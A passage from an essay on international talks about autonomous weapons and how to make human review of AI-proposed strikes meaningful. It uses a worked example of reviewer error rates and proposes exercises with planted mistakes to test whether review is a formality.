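- a ban on using a weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires;
- a rule against substantial changes to a weapon's targets or mission without human approval;
- a limit on the number of attacks it may make by itself.

The last two would have kept a weapon's behaviour close to what its commander had judged before launch. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, cites an anonymously sourced account that American and Russian diplomats deleted the words "predictable and reliable" during the final 15 hours. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the talks' report did not reflect all the progress, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

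Some states think existing law is enough. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said on the last day that it understood the references to control and human judgment as neither setting a new legal standard nor requiring constant direct control. The United States opposed the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects, arguing that another clause already required lawful use. Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the available information, but does not require users to foresee a weapon's effects before using it.

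These states are right that existing law obliges someone to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. But if Johansen is right that the law does not specify at what point in the process a human must do this, an army can claim to comply by pointing to a meeting held days before the attack. A new rule could specify when the weighing must happen and require records of it, without specifying how many deaths are excessive.

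The report's definition also seems to leave out systems like Lavender. It covers weapons *capable* of identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by an operator, and software that only proposes targets does not engage them. EJIL: Talk! notes that parts of a larger network might still count if they can contribute to such an attack. But an officer who approves proposed targets at 20 seconds each has intervened as an operator, so the definition would not obviously apply to the cases where reports of hurried review have caused most concern.

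The treaty's review conference in November had to decide what to do with the report. Brazil, Austria and five other states proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Decisions require consensus, and *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week while the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Early on 21 November the states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, but did not commit to making it binding. NPR's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement", while campaigners accused the military powers of weakening it. Each state will therefore largely decide for itself what its reviewers have to do until at least 2028.

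### When a reviewer adds judgement

A reviewer adds judgement only if they are more likely to refuse mistaken proposals for attacks than sound ones. Let *a* be the share of mistaken proposals the reviewer refuses and *b* the share of sound ones they refuse. If *a* = *b*, review can reduce the number of attacks but not the share that are mistaken.

Suppose a system proposes 1,000 strikes, of which 100 rest on a serious mistake, such as taking an abandoned tank for a working one.

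| Reviewer | Mistaken strikes approved | Sound strikes approved | Share of approved strikes that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses 5% of everything | 95 | 855 | 10% |
| Refuses 60% of mistaken strikes and 5% of sound ones | 40 | 855 | About 4.5% |

Both reviewers refuse some strikes, so the first could look diligent if an army reported only its refusal rate. To tell them apart, the army could plant mistakes in the files it uses for exercises. For example, a file might include a recommendation to strike the tank and, on page six, a report that the crew has left. If officers approve such strikes as readily as the others, their review is a formality. The army could then test whether more time or fewer cases per shift would help.

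The exercise would also show whether officers do better when they think before seeing the machine's answer. A commander could read about the assault, write down the most civilian deaths that stopping it would justify, and only then see the estimate of 3. Writing the number first makes the commander consider the military advantage instead of just checking whether the estimate is below a limit. It also leaves a record that an investigator can question later.

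A computer can confirm that the officer opened the drone footage, gave a reason, wrote down a number before seeing the estimate and had the authority to refuse. It can also block the weapon's release if the approval is more than an hour old. But it cannot check whether the officer thought about the residents. If a rule requires every review to last five minutes, officers may just wait out the time without thinking about them.

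Planted mistakes work because everyone who knows the tank is abandoned agrees on the right answer. For the assaulting tank, one careful officer might write down a limit of 2 deaths and refuse the strike, and another might write down 5 and approve it. Both would have made the judgement that the software left out, but the residents' lives would depend on which officer was on duty.
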